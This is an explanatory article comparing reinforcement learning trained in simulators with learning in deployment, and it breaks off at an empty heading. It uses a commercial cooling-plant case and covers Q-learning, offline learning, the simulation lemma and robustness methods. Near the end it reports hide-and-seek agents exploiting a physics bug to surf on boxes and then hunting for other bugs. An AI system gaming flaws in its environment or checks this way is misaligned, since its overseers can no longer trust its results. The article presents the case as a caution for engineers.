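# Reinforcement learning for real-world problems: training in simulators versus learning in deployment

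## How reinforcement learning works and why the place of learning matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and adjusts its later choices to increase the total of these numbers over time, without being given the right answer for each decision. The method became famous through games, above all Go and the Atari video games. Practical uses came more slowly. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists personalised notifications at Facebook, electronic trading at J.P. Morgan and some work in robotics and manufacturing.

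In indirect use, the agent learns through trials in a simulator, a program that imitates the real setting, and people examine the result before relying on it. In direct use, it learns from what its actions do to real machines, markets, patients or customers.

### The learning loop

Cooling a large building is one example. A chiller plant cools water, pumps send it through the building to absorb heat, and cooling towers release that heat into the outside air. Fixed rules ordinarily determine which machines run and each one's target, or setpoint, such as a water temperature. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane let a learning agent choose the setpoints in two real facilities.

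Their loop repeats every five minutes. The agent reads the sensors and picks a group of settings, the plant runs on those settings, and meters measure how much energy it uses. The loop then starts again with new sensor readings. At regular intervals, in this case once a day, a learning algorithm uses the accumulated records to update the agent, so each day's choices draw on the previous day's results.

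The state is the situation in which the agent makes a decision. In the cooling plant, it consists of 50 readings, including temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. Strictly speaking, a state should contain everything that affects what happens next, but sensors rarely capture that much. For example, no reading in the plant directly shows how much dirt has collected inside a heat exchanger. The action is what the agent chooses, in this case 12 settings. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The reward function assigns a number to each step. For the cooling plant, that number is the negative of the energy used, so using less energy earns more reward. The reward rates the action the agent took but does not show which action would have been better.

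### What the agent maximises

A setting that saves energy in this five-minute interval may cost more in the next. The agent therefore aims at a sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. If r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and π the policy, the objective is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum:

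$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The symbol E stands for an average over all random factors, such as the weather or the number of people in the building.

Suppose one setting uses 50 kilowatt-hours now and 50 in the next interval, while another uses 55 now and 40 next. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the first scores −50 − 45 = −95 and the second −55 − 36 = −91, so the agent prefers the second. With γ at 0.4, the scores are −70 and −71, so it prefers the first. An agent with a low discount factor is short-sighted because it gives less weight to later energy use. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a discount factor of γ corresponds roughly to planning over 1/(1 − γ) steps. At 0.99 that is 100 steps, or a little over eight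 hours if the agent makes a decision every five minutes.

The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy would only need to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

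It has to estimate them, though, and this is where the update comes in. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard method, Q-learning, which corrects an old estimate with each new piece of experience:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the estimate for a setting is −95. The plant then uses 48 kilowatt-hours, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of −40. With γ at 0.9, the target for the estimate is −48 − 36 = −84. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −93.9. A usable policy may take many thousands of these updates. The cooling team used a simpler target, the plant's average power over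 a fixed period after each action, and trained neural networks to predict it.

### Exploration and the necessary mistake

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one. Exploration means trying other actions to learn their effects. In the simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. With ε at 5%, a cooling controller would make about 14 of its 288 decisions a day at random.

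The cooling project shows what happens without exploration. The team had less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller, which always did the same thing under the same conditions and never changed many of its settings. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the state alone, without using the settings. Their predictions fitted the records well but were of little use for control, which requires predicting what would happen under different settings.

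During exploration, an agent that learns only by trial finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of an energy controller that switches off a hospital's power before learning not to.

The argument holds strictly only for an agent that has nothing but its own trials to learn from. A neural network can generalise from a mild error to a worse one of the same kind, and designers can forbid known dangers in advance. However, Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise a violation when they saw one, but had great difficulty listing every possible violation beforehand in a form that software could use. The agent may still have to learn about any unlisted violation by committing it.

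### Why there is a choice of place

The cooling plant produces around 300 samples a day. Suppose, for illustration, that a learning algorithm needed a million steps. The plant would take more than nine years to supply them, but the facility manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. A simulator that computed a thousand steps a second would need about 17 minutes. Engineers can also run hundreds of copies of a simulator at once, while they usually have only one plant.

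Other real settings are even slower. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) mentions systems in which a single step lasts months, and drug therapies whose results may take as long to appear. Real trials also cost money. Most physical systems can damage themselves or their surroundings, sometimes irreversibly, whereas a bad action in a simulator wastes only a little computing time.

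Training in a simulator is often the better choice where a good simulator exists, but good simulators are hard to build. Engineers can model a building's heat load with physics software such as EnergyPlus, but Luo and colleagues judge the effort hard to justify for an older building that has no model yet. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put data-centre cooling plants among the systems too complex to model properly. Even a careful simulator leaves a reality gap, the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs in the real setting. Building a good simulator also takes a great deal of real data, so a shortage of data can hinder both simulator training and learning in deployment.

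### The obstacles of 2019 and those that remain

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues named nine obstacles to explain why reinforcement learning had done so well in simulated environments but made so little progress outside them. A year later, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) defined each obstacle formally, measured its effect on leading algorithms and released a set of test environments that reproduce all nine. The cooling project that Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 faced every one of these obstacles in some form.

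| Obstacle named in 2019 | The cooling plant |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of an earlier controller | Less than a year of records, with many settings that never varied |
| Few samples from the real system | About 300 a day |
| Many continuous measurements and actions | 50 readings and 12 settings; the software sampled 100,000 candidate actions for each decision |
| Safety limits that the system should never, or rarely, break | 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the readings that follow |
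| Hidden or changing conditions | Heat exchangers clogged up; sensors drifted, then jumped after recalibration |
| Unclear or competing goals | Energy use against comfort and equipment limits, with no agreed price for a small violation |
| Operators who want explanations | The agent sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, because this saved more power in the chillers |
| Decisions in real time | A choice within one minute of fresh readings |
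| Delays in sensors, equipment or rewards | Water flow responded in about five minutes; the order in which chillers start could change only every few weeks, so the team left it out |

The list is now seven years old and predates much of the field's progress. Gazi and colleagues identify two main remaining challenges. The agent often cannot interact extensively with either the real setting or a faithful simulator, and the setting changes so much between deployments that people have to redesign the system. These correspond to scarce samples and changing conditions on the 2019 list. The survey also treats several other items on that list as open problems: past records that cover too few of the possible actions, important variables that the agent cannot observe, rewards that arrive late or seldom, and the risk of harming people by experimenting on them. The survey covers statistical problems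 in systems that interact with people, so problems it leaves out, such as computing speed, may also remain unsolved.

Its example of success is an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent learned entirely in simulation and then raced with a frozen policy, one that no longer changes in use. Crashes during training hurt nobody, and the rules of the game stayed the same. The case was also unusually favorable because the agent had to perform in a simulator too.

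HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that suggests walks to people who should exercise more, had none of these advantages. Too many suggestions can annoy people until they stop responding, which limits how much the system can explore. Its participants also changed, from sedentary adults in the American Midwest in the first deployment to adults with raised blood pressure in the next two and adults with obesity in the fourth. The designers could use data from one group as a starting point for the next, but they could not assume that the new participants would respond the same way.

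### The cooling controller trained each way

A cooling agent trained in a simulator doesn't control a real chiller while it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018), Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues at IBM Research in Tokyo built such an agent for a data centre simulated in EnergyPlus. They report a 22% improvement over the control method that comes with the software. The agent could overheat the simulated servers any number of times without damaging real ones, and engineers could study the finished policy for as long as they wished before connecting it to anything. However, the 22% improvement was measured in simulation, and only measurements on a real data centre could show how much of it carries over.

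Luo and colleagues trained their agent on the plant itself, without a simulator. It learned from the building's own records, retrained every day on the latest data, occasionally explored, and discarded any setting that it predicted would break a limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it handed control back to the old rules when no safe action remained. In three-month trials, the agent and the old rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand, ran the plant on alternate days. The agent used about 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a mixed-use commercial building. The savings grew during one trial, which may reflect learning, but the team also fixed software during that time and the autumn weather left more room for savings. The agent stayed within its limits most of the time, about as well as the old rules did, but any breaches happened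 in real buildings with people in them.

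## What counts as direct and as indirect use

The two cooling agents differ in more than the place where they learned. Engineers could examine the IBM agent's finished policy at leisure, whereas Luo and colleagues' agent kept learning after it took over the controls, which left a day at most to look over each version. Three questions separate these differences:

1. Does the data that updates the policy come from a simulator or from the real setting?
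2. Does updating continue after release?
3. Does anyone examine the policy before its actions affect people?

Use counts as indirect if the agent trains in a simulator and people examine the policy before they run it or act on what it shows. Updates have usually stopped by release. Use counts as direct if the policy is updated using the results of the agent's own actions in the real setting. These updates usually continue after release, and people check each new version briefly, if at all.

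Examining a policy means looking at what it does after training, while people can still reject it. The facility managers who listed limits for the cooling agent restricted a policy before it existed, so they were not examining it. Release means what Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call deployment in *Position*, which is putting a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes real decisions. An agent that learns from scratch on a real plant is never released in this sense, because it already runs the plant in its first trial.

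### Answers that come apart

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the usual answers account for only two.

A policy trained in a simulator can be deployed without anyone examining its behavior first. For example, a company could train a policy for warehouse robots in simulation, freeze it and install it the same day. This would not be indirect use, even though the data was simulated and the policy was no longer updating, because the warehouse staff would be the first people to see how it behaves.

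A system that learns from real data and keeps updating can still be tested before full release. Behdin and colleagues describe the system that Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with riders, which keeps updating its estimates from the outcomes of real matches. Before the global release, Lyft ran switchback experiments, alternating between policies in live service and measuring the effects. Such experiments can show that a learning procedure works, but not which policy it will have reached six months later, and they already affect the riders and drivers who take part.

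Updating can also fade out without anyone switching it off. In the Q-learning example, an error of 11 with a learning rate α of 0.1 moved the estimate by 1.1. If a schedule reduces α to 0.001, the same error moves the estimate by only 0.011. If α reaches zero, the policy is frozen even though the learning software is still running.

Even the source of the data can be mixed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a way of training robot policies that draws on both sources in every update:

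$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta \, L_{\text{demo}}(\theta)$$

The loss, which training tries to make small, has two terms. The first comes from trial and error in the simulator. The second grows when the policy, whose adjustable numbers are θ, departs from a set of real demonstrations, and β sets the weight of this term. The demonstrations keep the policy from forgetting real-world conditions while it trains in simulation. All the trial and error happens in the simulator, so this training counts as indirect use as long as someone examines the result.

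### The hard cases

| Case | Source of the data | Updating after release | Examination | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator-trained policy run frozen, as in balloon and fusion control | Simulator | None | Possible, with no time limit | Indirect, if someone examines it |
| Simulated policy read only as advice, such as a tax schedule from a simulated economy | Simulator | The policy itself never runs | Necessary, since people must read it to act on it | Indirect |
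| Offline learning from hospital records | Real setting, but the actions were the doctors' | None | Possible before release | Neither |
| Retraining every few months on fresh logs | Real setting, including results of the policy's own actions | In steps | Possible before each new version | Direct, from the second round |
| Simulator training followed by real-world tuning | Simulator, then real setting | Throughout the tuning | Covers the starting policy only | Indirect, then direct |
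| Model that adapts within a conversation while its weights stay fixed | The conversation is an input and trains nothing | None in the weights | Covers the weights but not every conversation | Not direct, though it shares a difficulty with direct use |

The first two rows are the clearest. Treating a policy's output as advice gives the stronger protection, because a person has to decide before anything happens, though that person may decide badly.

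#### Records of other people's decisions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset of someone else's past decisions and acts only after training is complete. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the more common arrangement, in which the agent stores its own experience in a buffer and each new version of the policy adds to it.

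Suppose a hospital's records show that 80 of 100 patients recovered on a low dose of a drug and 70 of 100 on a medium dose. No doctor ever gave a high dose. A neural network will still produce an estimate for the high dose, and if that estimate is 90%, a policy that takes the action with the highest value will prescribe it. In direct use, the agent would try the high dose and correct its estimate from the results, putting patients at risk. It could do the same in a simulator without that risk, provided that the simulator was accurate for high doses. An agent trained offline, using only the records, can't correct the estimate before release. Levine and colleagues call this problem distributional shift and treat it as one of the central difficulties of offline reinforcement learning.

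Researchers disagree about how to classify offline learning. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, counts it as direct learning in the real system, because the policy comes from real data and is harmed by every gap in that data. Hanna, in the university lecture *RL in the Real World*, follows the 2019 list of obstacles and treats offline data, simulators and learning on the real system as separate categories. A separate category is more useful for questions of safety, because an offline learner, unlike a direct learner, does not experiment on anyone while it trains, but it also has no simulator in which to discover its mistakes.

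A system can easily move from indirect to direct use. Hanna describes a warm start, in which engineers first train a policy to copy the logged decisions and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The copied policy performs acceptably from the first day, but it may steer later learning away from unfamiliar behaviour. Direct use begins when the agent starts learning from its own actions in the real world.

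#### Retraining on fresh logs

Retraining every few months also moves a system from offline learning to learning from its own actions, but the change is easier to miss. In the first round, the logs record what an earlier controller or a human did, so the learning is offline. After release, the logs record the results of the new policy's actions, and the second round learns from those, though the software may be identical in both rounds. The term "batch reinforcement learning" can blur this distinction. Levine and colleagues use it as another name for offline reinforcement learning, while *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids it because it can also mean learning in repeated batches with new data in each.

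Update frequency is a matter of degree. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions between daily updates and about 26,000 between quarterly ones. Cursor, a code-completion service, replaces its model within about two hours. A long interval gives people time to examine each version, but it also keeps a faulty version in use for longer. Behdin and colleagues count periodic retraining as continued learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, typically after performance has fallen below some threshold, even though the agent could decide for itself.

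#### Tuning a simulated policy on the real machine

Testing a policy trained in simulation does not show how it will behave after it is tuned on a real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, all starting from policies trained in simulation. In these runs, tuning with common default settings could destroy what the policy had already learned.

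Their explanation involves two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that chooses actions. The critic learned its estimates under the simulator's physics, so it overrates some actions on the real machine. The actor shifts towards those actions, which takes the robot into situations where the critic's estimates are even worse. One remedy is to correct the critic repeatedly before changing the actor. If each correction leaves at most a fraction q of the critic's error, M corrections leave at most q<sup>M</sup> of it. With q at 0.9, for illustration, 20 corrections leave at most about 12%. As and colleagues combined this delay with smaller changes to the actor and repeated training of the critic on earlier data, and training became stable on all three robots.

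Stable training makes a collapse less likely, but the policy still changes with every update, so anyone who approved the version trained in simulation has not approved the later versions.

#### Adapting with fixed weights

Suppose a user tells a language model in the third message to give all distances in kilometres, and the model does so from then on. If the model's observation includes the whole conversation so far, its policy counts as frozen, because only the input has changed. A new conversation starts without the instruction.

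Behdin and colleagues allow for another reading, in which the conversation counts as part of the agent's internal memory and adapting to it counts as learning. They leave open whether a conversation of limited length lets a model explore enough and work out which of its actions led to a good result. Which reading to use depends partly on a convention about where the policy ends and the memory begins. Under either reading, however long testers study the fixed weights, they can see only a tiny share of the conversations that might shape the model's behaviour.

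### Two roles for a simulator

Using a simulator does not settle whether a project counts as direct or indirect use either. Jiang came to this view through a misunderstanding with a collaborator about a wireless network. Jiang suggested building a simulator first, and the collaborator objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator meant a simulator accurate enough to produce the policy that would run the network, while Jiang wanted a crude one to test whether the planned learning procedure worked at all.

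Jiang calls an accurate simulator a digital twin and a crude one a "vibe simulator". With a digital twin, engineers train the final policy on simulated data and can ignore the real system's limits. For example, they can run millions of trials even if the real system would permit none. With a vibe simulator, they discard the simulated policy and keep the procedure: how to collect data, which algorithm to run on it and how to judge the result. They then use that procedure to train the final policy on data from the real system.

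This is why the crude simulator belongs to direct use, at least where the real agent will learn from its own actions. No simulated trial shapes the deployed policy, and examining the discarded policy reveals little about its successor. If the final policy comes from fixed records, the crude simulator is a rehearsal for offline learning. The same reasoning explains why the crude simulator must reproduce the real system's restrictions, a rule that would make no sense for a digital twin. A rehearsal for the cooling plant would have to supply only 300 samples a day and begin with records in which many settings never varied. It might have shown the team early that networks trained on such records ignore the settings. A rehearsal can rule out a procedure before anyone tries it on the real system, although, as Jiang admits, success in rehearsal doesn't guarantee success there.

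Jiang traces an old dispute about the Go-Explore algorithm to the same confusion. Go-Explore solved the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by repeatedly resetting the game to positions it had already reached, and researchers argued over whether this was cheating. Resetting is legitimate if the simulator is a digital twin, but the result does not carry over if the game stands in for a real system that can't be reset.

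Jiang counts later tuning on the real system as a variant of the digital-twin approach because the simulator plays a similar role in both. Under the three questions, the simulator training and the later tuning are separate cases, because people can be harmed during the tuning regardless of what the simulator contributed.

### Simulator transfer and data-efficient learning

Whittlestone and colleagues divide the field into two related research programmes for getting reinforcement learning into the real world. One transfers policies from simulation, for instance by randomly varying the simulator's lighting and friction so that the policy learns to cope with differences. The other aims to have agents learn from far less data, so that trials in the real setting become practical. A leading way to do this is to have the agent learn a model of its environment and plan with it, in effect building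 its own simulation to learn in. The two approaches support each other, because better methods for learning models from real data also help engineers build better simulators.

The division between direct and indirect use mostly concerns where the data comes from. It leaves open whether the policy keeps changing and who examines it. Whittlestone and colleagues worry that if transfer from simulators became reliable, companies could train agents in private and release them only when finished. The public would then get fewer early warnings, and companies could avoid oversight more easily. An examination before release is therefore a weaker safeguard when only the developer carries it out. Whittlestone and colleagues also expect that people will want systems to keep learning after release, however good simulators become. If so, direct use would often follow successful transfer.

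### The same words in textbooks and control theory

"Direct" and "indirect" already have another meaning in reinforcement learning. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, took this meaning from control engineering. An indirect method builds an explicit model of the system from observations and uses it to work out the control rule, while a direct method finds the rule without such a model. For example, an indirect controller for a chiller would learn how the water temperature responds to each setting, then use that to calculate the best settings. A direct controller would only keep a score for each setting in each situation, as Q-learning does.

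*Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of McGill University lecture slides based on Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, still uses "direct RL" to mean improving the policy straight from experience, and notes that improving it through a model is sometimes called indirect. The two approaches are also commonly called model-free and model-based. Sutton and colleagues described a hybrid, Dyna, that learns simultaneously from real experience and from experience generated by its model.

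The textbook distinction is about how a system learns, while the distinction between direct and indirect use is about where it learns and with what consequences. An experiment with a four-legged robot shows that the two do not always match. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) put the robot on its back and let it learn to walk without a ready-made simulator. As it moved, an algorithm called Dreamer used its sensor records to train a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. The policy practised on predicted sequences of up to 16 steps, and the robot then used the improved policy to gather more records. The robot rolled over within five minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later and walked after roughly an hour. When the team began pushing it, it learned within ten more minutes to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

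This is direct use because all the model's predictions are based on data from the physical robot, learning continued while the robot operated, and nobody approved the policy between updates. Textbooks call this kind of learning indirect because the policy improves through a model. Wu and colleagues also ran a model-free algorithm on the same robot, which was direct in both senses. With the same small amount of data, it learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. The published learning curve comes from a single run, so the size of the gap between the two algorithms is uncertain. *World Models* (2026), a later survey, reports that a robot arm in the same project learned to pick and place objects in ten minutes, but Wu and colleagues report that one of their two arms took eight hours to reach 2.5 objects a minute.

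Conversely, direct reinforcement learning can be put to indirect use. A successful recipe for many robot tasks, described by As and colleagues, is to train a model-free algorithm such as PPO on thousands of simulated robots at once. This is direct reinforcement learning in the textbook sense, but it counts as indirect use if engineers examine the policy before installing it.

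## How a simulator's errors reach the real world

A policy trained in a simulator fits that simulator, including its errors, whichever algorithm engineers use. Some of these errors make no difference on the real machine, but others make the policy fail there, even if the simulator passed every check its builders thought of. An error's effect depends heavily on how long it can build up and whether the policy has learned to rely on it.

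### Where simulators differ from the real setting

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write the reality gap as a subtraction:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here ψ is any performance measure that engineers apply in the same way in the simulator and the real world. If a cooling policy saves 20% of the energy in the simulator and 12% in the building, the gap is 8 percentage points.

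The gap between simulation and reality can arise in four parts of the learning loop. A simulated agent often observes the whole state exactly, while a real one has noisy sensors that miss some of it. Simulated actions usually take effect at once, while real valves and motors respond late. The same action in the same state may lead to a different next state in reality than in the simulator. And designers tend to write the reward with the simulator in mind, so it may not cover situations that occur only in reality. Behdin and colleagues add that friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, and that a robot's dynamics change as it wears out.

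A simulator can also leave something out. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A policy trained there keeps driving when an ambulance approaches, because a road looks the same to it with or without one. More training in the simulator can't help, since no simulated trial includes an emergency vehicle.

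One remedy is to have a person correct the agent or demonstrate the task in a limited number of real situations, then train a classifier to predict where else the agent has blind spots, so that it can ask for help there. A single unacceptable action proves that there is a blind spot, but acceptable actions can't rule one out, because real situations that look the same to the agent may differ. The method worked better than simpler ones in two games. It assumes that blind spots are correlated with something the agent can observe, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

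### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a mathematical limit on the damage a simulator can do by wrongly predicting what happens next. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof.

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator gets the rewards right. Let P(s′|s, a) be the real probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let P̂(s′|s, a) be the simulator's probability. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the absolute differences add up to at most e:

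$$\sum_{s'} \left|P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\right| \le e$$

For example, a real pump might have a 1% probability of failing in any step, and the simulated pump a 0.5% probability. The probabilities of failing differ by 0.005, and so do the probabilities of continuing to run. Adding these differences gives an e of 0.01.

Now run the same policy in both. Its value in a state is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Writing P(s′|s) for the probabilities once the policy has chosen its action, the real value V and the simulated value V̂ are

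$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\hat V(s')$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting the same quantity, γ ΣP̂V, then splits the difference into two terms:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left(P - \hat P\right) V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P \left(V(s') - \hat V(s')\right)$$

The term with P − P̂ is the change in value caused by this step's error. With rewards between 0 and 1, any value lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from V leaves this term unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the range, 1/(2(1 − γ)), leaves values no further from zero than 1/(2(1 − γ)). This step's error therefore changes the value by at most γe/(2(1 − γ)).

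The other term carries the errors of later steps. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. An average of such differences cannot exceed D, so this term is at most γD. Together,

$$D \le \frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D$$

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

$$D \le \frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error at one step can affect the reward at every later step, and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which an error can occur.

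With e at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 0.45, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 49.5 out of 100. The same simulator can therefore be off by up to 4.5% of the highest possible value when the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, and by up to nearly half when it plans about 100 steps ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards do less damage. An error of 0.01 in every reward adds at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 point out of 100 when γ is 0.99.

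These figures describe a worst case, and the lemma overstates even that. Its proof charges for a fresh error at every step, including in runs where the simulator and the real system have already parted ways. Lobel and Parr keep track of how much the two still overlap, and obtain the exact limit:

$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}$$

For e = 0.01, the simulated and real values can differ by at most 0.43 out of 10 when γ is 0.9, and by 33.1 out of 100 when γ is 0.99. A simple machine reaches this limit. In the simulator it earns 1 at every step forever, but in reality it has a 0.5% chance of breaking at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With γ at 0.99, its value is 100 in the simulator and 66.9 in reality.

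Few systems are this sensitive to errors. A cooling plant that gets too warm in one interval can recover in the next, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The effect of an error also depends on whether the policy encounters it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulator. A driving simulator can model ice badly without harming a policy that drives only in summer. But training changes which states a policy reaches, so an error that was harmless at first can matter later.

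### Why optimisation makes errors worse

The lemma compares one policy in two settings, but engineers use the simulator to choose among policies, so two errors can combine. The simulator may underestimate the policy that is best in the real world by as much as the bound, and overestimate the policy that scores highest in simulation by the same amount. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing the highest-scoring policy can therefore be up to twice the bound. At γ = 0.9, this maximum loss is 0.9 out of 10. At γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100 under the original lemma, which guarantees almost nothing, and about 66 under the exact limit.

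Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score also tends to select errors in that policy's favour. Suppose a thousand policies would each earn exactly 50 in the real setting, and the simulator misjudges each one independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The average simulated score is still about 50, but the highest will be about 56.5. Someone who installs that policy expects 56.5 and gets 50. If one policy really was worth 52, an unlucky error could easily hide it. A training run tries far more than a thousand variants, and each update moves the policy towards whatever has just scored well.

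Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to train in. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. An error that random actions would trigger once in ten thousand steps can then occur in every episode.

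*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the well-known case of Baker and colleagues, who trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a playground with walls, ramps and movable blocks, built in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders found they could run away forever, so they always won. After the researchers fixed this, they saw the kind of strategies they had hoped for. Hiders built forts from the blocks, and seekers found ways in. Eventually the seekers discovered a bug in the physics that let them surf on top of boxes and get around the forts.

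This bug is harmless in a game, but a warehouse robot trained in a simulator with the same bug would depend on a movement that no real robot can make. The researchers could fix the bug because they saw it, but the agents then searched for others to exploit.

### The remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means fitting the simulator to measurements. Engineers run the real machine, record what it does, and adjust the simulator's friction, masses and delays until it reproduces the recordings. This assumes that the equations have the right form and only the numbers are wrong. Suppose a chiller simulator has no term for dirt in the heat exchanger. Fitting it to a dirty plant may lower the simulated efficiency of the pumps instead. The simulator will then match the recordings but wrongly predict what happens when a policy runs the pumps harder. Fitting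 also assumes that the recordings cover the conditions the new policy will create, and that the machine doesn't change afterwards.

Where engineers can't pin a parameter down, they can vary it. Under parameter randomisation, also called domain randomisation, each simulated episode draws its friction, delays or lighting from a range, and training looks for the policy with the best average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

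Here ξ stands for one draw of the parameters, and J<sub>ξ</sub> for the policy's score in the simulator with those parameters. The hope is that the real machine will behave like one more draw. That requires the true values to lie within the range, and the simulator to have parameters for the important ways it differs from reality. If the simulator has no ambulances, for example, varying its friction values will not add them.

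Da and colleagues report that randomising a simulator very widely can destabilise training until it fails. Some teams therefore start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves, and a method called automatic domain randomisation does this without hand-tuning. The gains from randomisation on real hardware can be modest. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment on a scaled-down road testbed in which a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time through a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without noise.

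An average can hide a disaster, so another approach is to train for the worst plausible simulator:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi \in U}\; J_{\xi}(\pi)$$

U is the uncertainty set, the collection of simulators that engineers consider possible. An invented example with two policies for a delivery robot shows how the two objectives can disagree:

| Floor | Score of policy A | Score of policy B |
|---|---|---|
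| Dry | 90 | 60 |
| Dusty | 80 | 60 |
| Wet | 10 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 58.3 |
| Worst | 10 | 55 |

Randomising over the three floors favours A, and training for the worst case favours B. If the real floor is nearly always dry, using B loses a third of the possible score in exchange for protection that is seldom needed.

Engineers rarely list every simulator in the uncertainty set U. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead trains a second agent, an adversary, which applies disturbance forces to the first and learns which ones do the most harm. On the scaled-down road testbed, a policy trained against an adversary did better than one trained with random noise. However, engineers must choose the adversary's strength. If it is too weak, the policy stays fragile, and if it is too strong, the policy becomes overly cautious or learns nothing. Dann and colleagues object that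 standard robust methods require engineers to know the uncertainty set beforehand, which nobody does when the simulator is built from data. Disturbance forces can also imitate only some errors, such as a gust of wind or a sticky joint, but not a sensor that gives wrong readings.

All of these methods try to close the gap before release, which can greatly reduce the amount of real experience needed. Behdin and colleagues cite research on transfer in which robotic grasping took 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000. But they object that a policy that stops learning after release will encounter conditions that were not in any training phase. Tuning the policy on the real machine is an alternative, but it has its own risks.

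### Simulators learned from data

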